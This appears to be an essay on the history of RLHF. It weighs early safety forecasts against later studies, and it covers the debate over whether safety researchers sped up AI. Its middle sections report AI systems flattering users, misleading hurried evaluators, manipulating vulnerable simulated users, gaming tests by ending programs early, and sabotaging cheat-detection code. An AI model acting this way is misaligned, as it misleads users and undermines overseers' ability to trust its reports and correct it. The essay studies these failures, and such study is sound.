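In November 2016 Christiano thought there was more than a 10% chance that people would build general AI without any qualitatively new ideas about intelligence. He expected that if such a system became superhuman, it would most likely be trained with reinforcement learning. Amodei also took the possibility seriously. According to *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, he thought the risk would be much higher if general AI required only extensions of existing methods and a lot of scaling.

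The leading models of 2026 fit this picture fairly well. They are very large neural networks that learn by gradient descent, first from text and then partly through reinforcement learning. The transformer, released in June 2017, was an important advance in network design, not a new theory of intelligence. Christiano's picture was less accurate in imagining a system that learned to play games with superhuman skill and flexibility, since today's models got most of their general knowledge by predicting text.

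"More than 10%" is also a hard forecast to score. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance deserves more credit when it happens than someone who gave it 1%, but much less than someone who gave it 60%. Christiano's decision that the possibility was important enough to work on immediately is better evidence of his foresight.

His 2014 prediction was less accurate. *Approval directed agents* described black-box search, which selects systems by their behaviour alone, as worrying but fortunately unlikely. Training a large neural network is not quite black-box search, but it has many of the features that worried him.

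### When the score stops meaning anything

Several early texts warned that a system would find actions that people, or the reward models standing in for them, rated too highly. This can happen because the reward model copies people's judgements poorly or because the judgements themselves are wrong.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the first problem. The OpenAI researchers needed far more judgements than they could afford from people, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled about 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised answers against the small models and used the gold model to check whether the answers had really improved.

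They measured the amount of optimisation as $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. One way to optimise is to write $n$ answers and keep the one that the small reward model scores highest. For this method, the gold score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ reflects how useful the small reward model is at first and $\beta$ how quickly it becomes misleading. For reinforcement learning the curve was $d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, with different values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

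Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25. The gold score then peaks at 1.0 when $d$ is 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. Choosing the best of about 22,000 raises $d$ to 3 and lowers the gold score to 0.75. The small reward model would give a higher score to the answer chosen from the larger set, but that answer would usually be worse.

Larger reward models and more data both delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. In reinforcement learning, a KL penalty did not improve the best trade-off between gold score and distance from the starting policy. Its effect resembled stopping training early.

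The experiment is strong evidence that optimising against an imperfect copy of the gold model eventually backfires. It does not show what happens when people are mistaken, because the gold model's scores were correct by definition.

### Flattery

People do make systematic mistakes, and one of the best documented is preferring answers that agree with them. Researchers call the resulting model behaviour sycophancy.

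*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), a study led by Anthropic researchers, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised a piece of writing more when users said they liked it. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When asked "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

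Sharma and colleagues then looked for the cause in 15,000 human comparisons that Anthropic had used for training. They used a language model to describe how the two answers in each pair differed, for example in how truthful or well written they were, and a statistical model to predict from these differences which answer people had preferred. Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors. In a separate test, people sometimes preferred a persuasive answer that endorsed a common misconception over a correct one, especially when the misconception was hard to spot.

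Human ratings only partly explain sycophancy. Some of it was present before Anthropic's reinforcement learning began, and *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022) also found it in large models that had only learned to predict text. A model can learn to agree by imitating people who agree with one another, and human raters then often reward it for agreeing.

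In April 2025 the same weakness appeared in a model with a very large number of users. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later, after users complained that it praised almost anything they wrote. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

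OpenAI said that several changes had each looked beneficial but had probably done harm together. One was the new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy. The update did well in automatic tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

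This is a clear case of what *Approval directed agents* warned about. The wider problem continued after the withdrawal. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants in its experiments also rated sycophantic answers as better, so training on such ratings would tend to reinforce the behaviour.

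### Convincing people of wrong answers

Flattery is fairly easy to recognise once someone points it out. Safety researchers worried more about work that raters could not judge properly even when they tried.

*Informed oversight*, a page by jessicat dated March 2016, argued that a system could exploit its overseer's errors even if the overseer was smarter than the system. Pursuing the overseer's reward is as good as pursuing the true value of the output only if the system cannot predict those errors. A system that can predict them can earn more reward by aiming for outputs that the overseer overrates.

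Christiano gave the example of a system that has to draw an original picture. The system could copy an existing picture with a few changes, which requires looking at only one picture. The overseer would have to compare the result with every picture in existence to be sure it was original.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested something similar with real people. One model answered questions about long passages, and another wrote short programs. Evaluators had 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether an answer was correct, and the researchers knew the right answers.

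After RLHF, people approved of the models' answers more often, even though the answers were no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading task and 18 on the programming task. The reading model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to argue consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote programs that passed simple tests but were harder to read, which made their errors harder to find.

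Nobody asked the models to deceive, and the study did not show that they intended to. The time limit made the evaluators' job harder. Only the reading task used a reward learned from preferences, since the programming reward came from a few simple tests chosen to resemble what a hurried person might check. Still, the results closely match the prediction that training on approval can reward models for being convincing as well as for being right.

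There is less evidence about deliberate manipulation. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained models on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the others normally. The experiment shows that this behaviour can emerge, but not how common it is, because simulated users may be much more predictable than real ones.

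### Is unaided judgement a ceiling?

Christiano's stronger claim was that the weaker of the system and its overseer would limit the quality of the system's decisions. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) suggests that the limit is less strict. OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4 on answers from a much weaker model, about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 did far better than the weaker model and, with the best method, came close to GPT-3.5. It had learned the intended task without copying all of the weaker model's errors. But the same approach recovered much less of GPT-4's ability when the task was predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer.

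Developers also got around the limit in a way Christiano had not emphasised, by using programs to check results in mathematics and programming. Such checks can allow a system to surpass the people training it.

AI help for raters does seem useful for work without such a check. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues gave people criticisms written by a model, which helped them find about 50% more flaws in summaries. The original claim was therefore too strict as a general rule, but it was right that people would need help.

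### Cheating without a human rater

Some well-known recent failures have little to do with human ratings. While OpenAI was training a reasoning model on programming tasks, the model found ways to make tests pass without doing the work, such as by ending the program before the tests could run. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues described this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025).

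METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found similar behaviour in finished models. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of attempts at one set of research tasks but in less than 1% at another. In the first set, the model could see how its score was calculated, which may explain the difference. When METR asked o3 ten times whether such cheating matched the user's intentions, it answered no each time.

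Ernest Davis was right, in his old argument with Soares, that understanding what people want would be one of the easier problems. Soares was also right that this understanding would not be enough.

These cases support the general warnings about reward hacking in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, but not the claim about raters. If anything, they show that replacing people with automatic checks removes the errors caused by flattery but introduces others, because a program can detect only the problems that someone has written a test for.

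### Were the failures mild?

*Approval directed agents* predicted that careless ratings would make an agent half-hearted rather than hostile, and that people would soon notice. GPT-4o only partly fits this prediction. Users noticed within days and the model was not hostile, but its eagerness to please made it harmful. Wen's models fit less well, because their training rewarded answers whose faults were hard to see.

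Automatic scoring has produced worse results. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents that described ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat and began to misbehave in other ways. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts. Ordinary RLHF made it behave well in conversations but did not remove the problem from longer tasks.

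None of these systems is quite what Christiano described, because his agent was supposed to choose each action by predicting the overseer's considered opinion. The prediction therefore remains partly untested, but it was too optimistic as a description of the systems that companies built.

### Early warnings from weak systems

The hope that long-term problems would appear early has held up better. Amodei told Wiblin in 2017 that he wanted "a thread running from long term to short term", so that researchers could study a basic problem in weak systems and update their methods as AI improved. Reward hacking was such a problem, appearing in the boat race and later in summaries, chatbots and programming agents. Amodei also expected some problems to arise only in very powerful systems, and said he was much less confident that anyone could identify those in advance.

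After Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, alignment researchers were still arguing online about how much reassurance these successes should give. Some thought that models trained with human feedback had generalised good behaviour to new situations better than many had expected in 2022. Others replied that everyone had expected RLHF to work for a while, and that the hard case was still a system whose work people could not supervise.

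### Missed forecasts

Human feedback on language models and the first test of amplification took about 2.5 times as long as Christiano had planned. He was further off about what would come next. He had expected debate, and methods that split a task into easier parts, to start giving interesting results with models about the size of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3. He later wrote that he had been wrong by a factor of about a hundred.

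This matters because simple RLHF was supposed to be a step toward those methods. If they needed much larger models, safety researchers could have spent the intervening years on something that worked at a smaller scale, as Christiano acknowledged. But he described this expectation only in 2023, so readers cannot check exactly what he had predicted.

Debate eventually gave encouraging results. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had language models argue for opposite answers to questions about a passage that the judge could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. The questions came from the same collection as the reading task in Wen's study. The debaters' persuasive skill helped the judges when an opponent could challenge each argument, whereas Wen's evaluators had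 only one side's case.

### No forecast of a profitable product

No safety researcher is known to have predicted before 2018 that companies would make a great deal of money from systems trained on human feedback. Amodei came closest when he told The Register that the method could be useful for tasks such as writing and tech support. Those are two of the main uses of chatbots, but he did not say when they would arrive or how valuable they would be.

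Other predictions held up less well. Amodei expected companies to invest too little in safety research, but for human feedback, at least, that stopped being true within about five years. He also told Wiblin that his work might speed up AI progress a little, but called this "probably a minor effect". A critic of Christiano recalls him doubting, before ChatGPT, that RLHF would matter much commercially, because companies would otherwise have put more effort into it. The critic admitted this memory might be wrong.

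### What other researchers expected

Many mainstream researchers shared the more general predictions. Reinforcement learning specialists had known about badly chosen rewards for decades. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm described a simulated cyclist that rode in circles because it received a reward for moving towards a goal but no penalty for moving away. Mainstream researchers also recognised the value of human feedback. Markus Wulfmeier, an Oxford roboticist who had no part in the 2017 project, told The Verge that it was increasingly important to make human supervision more effective, and called the project "a small step in the right direction".

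*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier et al., 2017) gives a better idea of what the wider field thought. It reports a 2016 survey of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. On average, they gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within nine years, and a 50% chance within 45. Christiano's "more than 10%" does not look extreme beside these figures, though it was a claim about methods rather than dates. The researchers expected AI to write a good high-school essay by about 2026, and ChatGPT could write a passable one in 2022.

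Survey respondents were also asked about Stuart Russell's argument that a highly capable system with a slightly wrong objective could be dangerous. About 70% of those who answered thought it pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance. Most of them also thought the problem was less valuable to work on at the time than others in the field.

The safety researchers were more unusual in how they expected human judgment to fail. Translation researchers worried about noisy ratings, a problem that more data or better-trained raters can often fix. Christiano and others worried that a system would learn which errors its raters were likely to make, so that more training could make the problem worse.

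## The dispute over motives and over speeding up AI

Since early 2023, following ChatGPT's success, people who worry about advanced AI have argued over whether safety researchers helped bring it closer. The argument has taken place mostly in long online exchanges, and nearly everyone in it has a stake. Paul Christiano was defending four years of his own work. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, had been saying for two years that RLHF would help companies sell AI, and ChatGPT seemed to prove him right. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, made a detailed case against the safety researchers in *What just happened?* (2026), and he counts himself among those who went wrong. Sam Marks, who replied to Ngo, leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team and does the kind of work being criticized.

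These accounts are good evidence of what each person now believes, but weaker evidence of why anyone did the work in 2017, because by 2023 everyone knew how it had turned out.

### Christiano's defence

Christiano wrote in early 2023 that he still stood behind the work. He said he had thought since 2015 that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people, perhaps with AI help, judge its actions by their likely consequences, and to train it to take the actions they rated highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well until it could seize control, then act too quickly for anyone to stop it. But the remedies that interested him, such as amplification and debate, build on the basic method, so someone had to get it working first.

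Christiano thought a working version would have other benefits too. Few people would study how RLHF might fail if nobody had built it, and a real system would show which of the theoretical worries were justified. Much earlier alignment research mattered only if training on human judgements needed an impractical amount of feedback, so by measuring how much it needed, researchers could learn whether to drop that work. The field also needed practice at turning ideas into working systems. Christiano complained that Eliezer Yudkowsky often dismissed plans as too complicated to work, whereas Christiano's own experience was that people can build complicated things in small steps.

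Christiano responded to the charge that RLHF had sped up AI by arguing that it did not yet matter much to companies' income. He thought imitation worked nearly as well, and that others would have been bound to develop RLHF by the time it became important. Safety researchers are also a small part of the field and are not trying to make AI advance faster, so he expected their accidental contribution to be a small part of the total. He considered it unwise in any case to slow AI down by leaving it worse at doing what people want. He compared this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public resists new ones.

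The argument from numbers is weak by itself, because a small group can have a large effect if it works on the one thing holding a product back. Christiano accepted that the details of a particular case could overturn the argument, but thought his critics mostly hadn't looked at those details.

He also agreed that there would be a powerful argument against RLHF if training on human judgements could never lead to safe AI, because a first step in that direction would then be worth very little. But he did not believe this. He wrote that most arguments that the approach must fail apply only to systems more capable than people, and that nobody knows how much more capable they would have to be. He considered it an open question whether systems would learn to deceive their overseers despite simple precautions.

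In a footnote that he added much later, Christiano estimated how much his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI. He guessed that it had put him among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI, though not among the top 10. He also guessed that it had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer. These last two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days. But he called his estimates wild guesses, and they cover only his own work rather than that of the safety teams as a whole.

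### What ChatGPT's launch was worth

Habryka answered that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He said it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value, and he credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF.

Christiano thought the figure unreasonable at first. He objected that investment in AI also depended on the existence of OpenAI, decisions at Google, the surprising success of transformers, the release of GPT-3 and much else. If each of these got as much credit as Habryka gave ChatGPT, the total would far exceed the investment being explained.

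Habryka then broke the number down. He put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, counting what companies such as Google and Microsoft spent internally. He guessed that about half of this could vary from year to year, and that half of the variation depended on how well products did. That left $50 billion to $125 billion for products to explain, of which $10 billion is between 8% and 20%. He thought this a modest share for the most successful AI product of recent years. (Another commenter doubted that large companies could spend money so quickly and guessed that the main ones would invest about $50 billion between them. If so, ChatGPT's $10 billion would be a larger share of a smaller total.)

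Christiano replied that he had not realised how broadly Habryka was defining investment, and that he could probably accept an increase of 2% to 5%. He also found a flaw in his own objection. When independent causes combine, their variances add up, not their standard deviations. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred independent causes with standard deviations of $10 billion each can account for all of that variation, because $100 \times 10^2 = 100^2$. Many events can therefore each be worth $10 billion without double counting.

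Christiano and Habryka still disagreed about how much sooner the added investment would bring powerful AI. Christiano estimated that a 2% to 5% increase in total investment would bring it one to two weeks closer, or less than a week if the increase lasted only one year. For ChatGPT's launch as a whole, he estimated one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks.

Much of this gap comes from Habryka's assumption that the money ChatGPT attracted would go more directly towards general AI than most AI spending does, and so would count for three to five times as much. Multiplying Christiano's one to four weeks by three to five gives 3 to 20 weeks, which covers Habryka's whole range. Habryka also thought it possible that the launch had changed the race between companies much more than its direct effect on spending would suggest. He worried about more companies competing, and about Google and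 Microsoft making AI harder to regulate. Another participant replied that large companies often welcome rules that burden their smaller rivals.

Neither estimate is an estimate for RLHF, or for the people who developed it. To get from the launch to the safety researchers takes two more steps:

$$\text{time due to safety researchers} = L \times s \times t$$

Here $L$ is how much closer the launch brought powerful AI, $s$ is the share of that effect due to RLHF, and $t$ is the chance that nobody else would have had RLHF ready in time.

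| | Habryka | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the launch ($L$) | 8 to 16 weeks | 1 to 4 weeks |
| Share owed to RLHF ($s$) | At least half | Small, because imitation would have done nearly as well |
| Chance that nobody else would have had it ($t$) | High | Low |

Neither man put a number on every step, but an example shows how their differences multiply. If the launch brought powerful AI 12 weeks closer, half of that effect came from RLHF, and nobody else would have built a chatbot with RLHF, the safety researchers account for six weeks. If the launch brought it two and a half weeks closer, a tenth of that came from RLHF, and there was an even chance that others would have built such a chatbot, they account for less than a day. The second result is almost fifty times smaller, but the launch estimates differ only by a factor of about five. Most of the dispute is therefore about how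 good a chatbot could have been trained by imitation instead, on which the model comparisons give mixed evidence, and about who else would have built one with RLHF.

### Was anyone else about to build it?

Habryka pointed out that no laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system between the release of GPT-3 and that of ChatGPT. He put the gap at a year and a half, but it was almost two and a half years, which strengthens his argument. He left out Anthropic because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

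DeepMind is only an apparent exception. It described its RLHF chatbot, Sparrow, two months before ChatGPT came out, but Geoffrey Irving, who led that work, had started OpenAI's language team for safety reasons before he moved to DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, later said he had expected the method to fail because "just using RL seemed too easy". Ngo concludes that the three companies' assistants of 2022 all came largely from people who said they were working on alignment, and who justified the work by saying that someone else would do it anyway. The others doing the work were largely members of this same group.

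This is a serious problem for Christiano's defence, because it means that the three similar projects in 2022 are not evidence of three independent paths to the same idea. It does not show, however, that the rest of the field would have ignored RLHF for long, since groups outside the safety teams had already trained small language systems on people's ratings by 2019.

Christiano's own example was John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and turned to language models after GPT-3, and Christiano thought he would have arrived at RLHF or something just as good. Habryka objected that Schulman also cared about safety and would have avoided RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would help commercialise AI. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

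Both descriptions of Schulman fit what he did. He co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, but most of his research was on reinforcement learning in general, and he later gave practical reasons for moving to chat. The example is also less independent than Christiano's argument requires, because by the time Schulman turned to language models, his colleagues had spent years working out how to train them on human feedback.

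### Scaling up language models so that they could learn from feedback

Christiano thought there was a better case that safety researchers had done harm by helping to train large language models than by developing RLHF. The two are hard to separate, because some of the people who made the models larger gave learning from feedback as a reason for doing so.

Dario Amodei said so in 2019, in an interview with the journalist Karen Hao for what became her book *Empire of AI*. He told her that OpenAI wanted "a language model that humans can give feedback on and interact with", and that the model had to be strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. Ngo reports that Irving gave Sebastian Mallaby a similar account for *The Infinity Machine*. Irving recalled that the team had struggled to get language models to follow instructions, then decided to "just make the language models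 stronger". Amodei's remark is stronger evidence because he made it three years before ChatGPT, though he was describing his own project to a journalist and had reason to present it well.

The failure of Christiano's 2017 prototype fits what they said, at least for GPT-2, because learning from feedback did need stronger models than OpenAI had at the start. GPT-3 is much harder to explain this way. The larger of the two models that the safety team trained to summarise Reddit posts in 2020 was only about 4% of GPT-3's size, so research on feedback could have made a lot of progress with much smaller models.

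Hao describes other reasons for GPT-3. Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale up its language model as fast as possible but not release it immediately, so that the company could use its lead to make the model safe. Microsoft was about to supply a computer with 10,000 specialised chips, at a time when a few dozen counted as a lot, and Amodei wanted to use all of them at once. Some colleagues preferred to scale up more gradually. Others in the leadership backed him for their own reasons: Ilya Sutskever wanted to test his ideas about scale, Greg Brockman wanted to raise OpenAI's profile, and Sam Altman wanted to take the biggest risk possible.

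Money was also a factor. According to Hao, Bill Gates had doubts about Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI until researchers showed him an enlarged GPT-2 in April 2019. Ngo says Amodei also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China, and had written a long, unpublished document around 2018 arguing that scale was most of what AI needed. Human feedback was probably a real reason for GPT-2 and at most a small part of the reason for GPT-3.

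Accounts conflict over whether the safety researchers favoured scaling. Mallaby writes that Amodei, Irving and Christiano all did, and so, paradoxically, started a destabilising race. Christiano told Ngo that he did not support scaling up GPT-2. Both accounts date from years afterwards, so neither settles the matter.

Irving then took the idea to DeepMind, where he arrived in October 2019. Many senior people there thought that a system had to act in a real or simulated world to become generally intelligent, and they paid little attention to GPT-1 and GPT-2. Irving brought a paper he had written at OpenAI, "Language Is Enough", which argued that language already contains much of what people have learned from the world. He could not tell his new colleagues about OpenAI's unreleased models, but he made it clear that DeepMind was behind. In 2020 he and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's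 first large language model.

Estimates of this wider effect are far larger than those for RLHF alone. One commenter on Ngo's essay thought everything the AI safety community had done might have sped up AI by at most 24 to 48 months. Another critic of the safety researchers guessed that without OpenAI, a product like ChatGPT would have taken at least a few years longer. Hao goes further and writes that only OpenAI could have started the race to build enormous models. She notes that Google's leaders refused to pool their computing power for one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them. Ngo disagrees because computing keeps getting cheaper, so others could eventually have built such models for much less.

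### Nielsen's dilemma

Michael Nielsen, a scientist with no work on RLHF to defend, called practical alignment work "extremely accelerationist" in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023). His argument covers much more than RLHF. He compared ChatGPT with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users could easily get to do terrible things. If ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, he wrote, newspapers would still be covering AI on their inside pages. He argued that alignment techniques make a system more attractive to customers, investors and governments, which brings in the money and talent to build a stronger one. He compared these techniques to the mechanism that controls when a nuclear bomb goes off. That mechanism makes a bomb safe to own, but it also makes the bomb a threat, because nobody would build bombs that exploded at random.

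Nielsen admired Christiano's honesty in examining his own work, but thought Christiano had only partly acknowledged how much that work would speed up the development of dangerous systems. He also thought it misleading to divide AI research into safety and capabilities, because most concrete work on alignment improves both.

However, Nielsen did not conclude that people should stop. Researchers make progress most easily when they can test ideas on real systems, and they can easily fool themselves when the work is abstract. Someone who takes the danger seriously therefore has to choose between speeding up AI and giving up the most reliable way of learning how to make it safe. Nielsen wrote that he was "genuinely torn".

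By 2025 Nielsen was less torn. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) used RLHF as his main example of what he called market-supplied safety, meaning safety work that companies fund because it improves their products. He thought the greater danger was the destructive power that advanced AI would give people, even if they kept it under control. Others can remove a model's safeguards or use the same training methods for different ends, and a military or criminal group may have its own idea of good behaviour. He wrote that he believed many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic had made human extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely, and that he had never hoped so desperately to be wrong.

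Nielsen's general point is persuasive, but it does little to help judge the effect of RLHF alone. A model trained only to imitate polite, helpful answers is also much easier to sell than Tay. If companies could have made chatbots presentable in several ways, practical alignment work as a whole may have sped up AI a great deal while RLHF added little to what the other methods would have done.

Christiano answered the broader charge by saying that some acceleration is good. Without RLHF, he argued, people would have underestimated language models for longer, then reacted more abruptly when they found out what the models could do. Researchers use the word "overhang" for unused potential that has built up and that someone could exploit suddenly. Christiano preferred that training an AI system that could transform society cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because cheaper training would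 leave more room for sudden growth.

Ngo thinks this reasoning can excuse almost anything. People who wanted to speed up one ingredient of AI, such as algorithms or public awareness, would assume that another would hold progress back later. The supply of computer chips was supposed to be the last limit, but spending on chips and data centres has since risen sharply. AI investment made up 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025.

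One commenter who replied to him defended a narrower version of the overhang argument. In this version, starting earlier brings every stage of AI closer, but the most dangerous stage arrives when the world has fewer chips, so it should last longer and give people more time to respond. Another commenter answered that the dangerous stage now seems likely to coincide with the steepest growth in chips, which would make the timing about as bad as possible. Marks, who defends much of Christiano's reasoning, also wrote in his reply to Ngo that the overhang arguments look bad or half-baked in retrospect. They are probably the weakest part of the 2023 defence.

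### Can anyone tell safety work from capabilities work?

Ngo is more interested in how safety researchers reasoned than in how many weeks anyone gained. He sees very little difference between the series of papers that led to InstructGPT and what "a prescient capabilities-maximizer" would have done. In their theoretical work, the researchers often praised the safety of imitating people, but in their systems they went beyond imitation and used RLHF because it worked better. He thinks arguments about what would otherwise have happened are so flexible that ambitious people could use them to justify whatever they already wanted to do.

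The word "prescient" is a large concession. If the safety researchers chose the same experiments a far-sighted capabilities researcher would have chosen, they saw early what would make language models useful, whatever their reasons.

His examples vary in strength. He recalls Schulman presenting WebGPT as alignment research, arguing that a model able to look things up would be more honest. That was apparently enough to attract several people who wanted to work on alignment, and the project led directly to ChatGPT. A researcher then on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team replied that he remembered arguing against this reasoning. If he remembers correctly, some people found the reasoning weak before anyone knew the outcome.

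Ngo also finds it suspicious that Christiano's defence did not at first mention ChatGPT or the InstructGPT paper's evidence that RLHF had large effects, but Christiano did discuss ChatGPT at length with Habryka in the exchange that followed. Ngo misreads the InstructGPT result he relies on. He takes it to show that people preferred a small model trained with RLHF to a supervised model more than 100 times its size, but the larger model was GPT-3 without supervised fine-tuning.

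In another case he withdrew his evidence. He had cited the publication of OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws, which showed that models improve predictably with size, as a sign that Amodei would not hold back results that sped up AI. Commenters replied that OpenAI had delayed the paper for about six months, and one had heard that Amodei opposed publishing it. Motives are hard to infer from published work because people outside a company rarely see its internal disagreements.

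Some of the researchers' actions also fit Ngo's description poorly. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT, to do theoretical research. Jacob Hilton, who worked on WebGPT, later joined the same small organisation. One commenter pointed out that these moves are surprising if they mainly wanted influence. Ngo replied that people gain less from each further year at a leading company, so leaving after a few years is not very strong evidence against his description. Before Christiano left, his team had also put considerable effort into having AI systems help people summarise whole books, which had no obvious commercial use at the time.

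In his reply to Ngo, Marks defended the order in which the safety researchers had worked, arguing that a simple method gives researchers something to compare a complicated one with. If they had skipped RLHF and gone straight to debate, and debate had seemed to work, nobody could have said whether the arguments between AI systems had helped or whether the improvement came just from training on human judgements. Marks wrote that he would have made most of the same choices as Christiano, and that if those choices had made things worse, he ought to change his own plans. But he wanted the benefits counted as carefully as the costs.

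Ngo replied that nobody can do that reliably, because it would mean knowing how AI would have developed otherwise. He objected that researchers had claimed such knowledge when it suited them. Another commenter responded that showing people were rationalising would normally require showing that their arguments were bad, which depends in part on the size of the harm. Ngo agreed that he could not show that any careful assessment would condemn the work. He proposed that people treat appeals to what would otherwise have happened as rationalisation unless the speaker has shown unusual integrity. The same rule would make it hard to claim that ChatGPT brought billions of dollars into AI that would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

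A commenter mentioned that Yudkowsky, who was sceptical of Christiano's approach, had praised the safety team's 2020 study of summaries. Yudkowsky liked that the team had expected the method to break down if they pushed it too far, and had then measured when it did. Ngo called this a surprising and useful piece of evidence. It moved him a little towards thinking that the work had been "a reasonable bet at the time" and only looked bad in hindsight.

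Jan Kulveit, who studies AI alignment in Prague, raised a different problem: people get almost no credit for what they choose not to do. In early 2023 his group discussed ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to work through a problem, but decided not to publish them. The group later had trouble raising money and keeping staff, and he thought that publishing would have made it larger and better known. Similarly, histories of RLHF can't credit any researchers who saw what it could do and chose not to develop it.

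### A safer default, or the thing they feared

The most favourable reading of this history is that companies were going to build powerful AI anyway, and safety researchers got them to use a safer kind sooner. Christiano made a modest version of this argument to Habryka. Christiano thought that without RLHF, developers would have relied on cruder fixes that gave them no clear way to change a system's goals.

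Marks replied to Ngo that things could be much worse. AI systems as capable as today's could cause a great deal of harm, and he thought they mostly do not because they refrain from it. They could also lack the written reasoning that lets people roughly follow what they are doing, or be good at making money or attracting daily users but useless at anything a program cannot score, including AI safety research. He credited the use of language models, a broader cause than RLHF, for much of why things are not worse.

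DeepMind's earlier work gives some idea of the alternative to language models. Ngo, who worked there from 2018, remembers a team building a huge virtual world called Gaia, in which AI agents would develop intelligence partly by hunting and eating one another. He does not think anything came of it. But if Irving helped turn the company from projects like that towards language, and if language models are safer, then a safety researcher helped a better kind of AI become the default sooner.

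Ngo doubts that this was the real reason. He remembers colleagues arguing that language models were safer than agents trained by reinforcement learning, yet safety researchers at all three companies went on to train their language models by reinforcement learning. He writes that someone afraid of that method should have been very reluctant to pioneer it. One answer is that a brief round of training with a KL penalty keeps a model much closer to ordinary human writing than learning a game from scratch does. That answer is weaker now that developers use reinforcement learning far more heavily.

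Some alignment researchers also thought that RLHF was worse than the alternative. In the discussion of Christiano's defence, one argued that a model that only predicts text keeps a fairly faithful picture of the world, and that RLHF distorts this picture unpredictably and makes the model act more like an agent with goals. Christiano replied that supervised fine-tuning causes nearly all the same changes. He suspected that the two methods differed little in safety at the same level of usefulness, but said that only experiments could settle the question.

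Safety researchers helped to build ChatGPT, which drew money and talent towards building the systems they feared, those too capable for people to oversee. ChatGPT was not such a system, so their responsibility is real but less direct than a less favourable version of the story suggests. In that version, which is popular partly because it is so neat, the people who feared advanced AI invented RLHF and so built the thing they were afraid of. Nielsen comes close to saying they invented it when he writes that Christiano developed the method from the mid-2010s, but "invented" is wrong given the earlier academic work.

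### Credit and blame on the same terms

Habryka accused Christiano's side of inconsistency. He recalled that before ChatGPT, people working on RLHF had told him their work mattered because it might not happen without them, but that afterwards they said others would have done it anyway. A commenter on Ngo's essay called this kind of reasoning "accounting fraud", because it treats the good effects of the work as ones that would not have happened without the researchers, and the bad effects as ones that would have.

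Christiano denied having changed his mind. He said he had always believed that someone would eventually develop RLHF. He argued that by doing it early, his team could move on to harder problems sooner, and that others would have had the method too by the time it mattered commercially.

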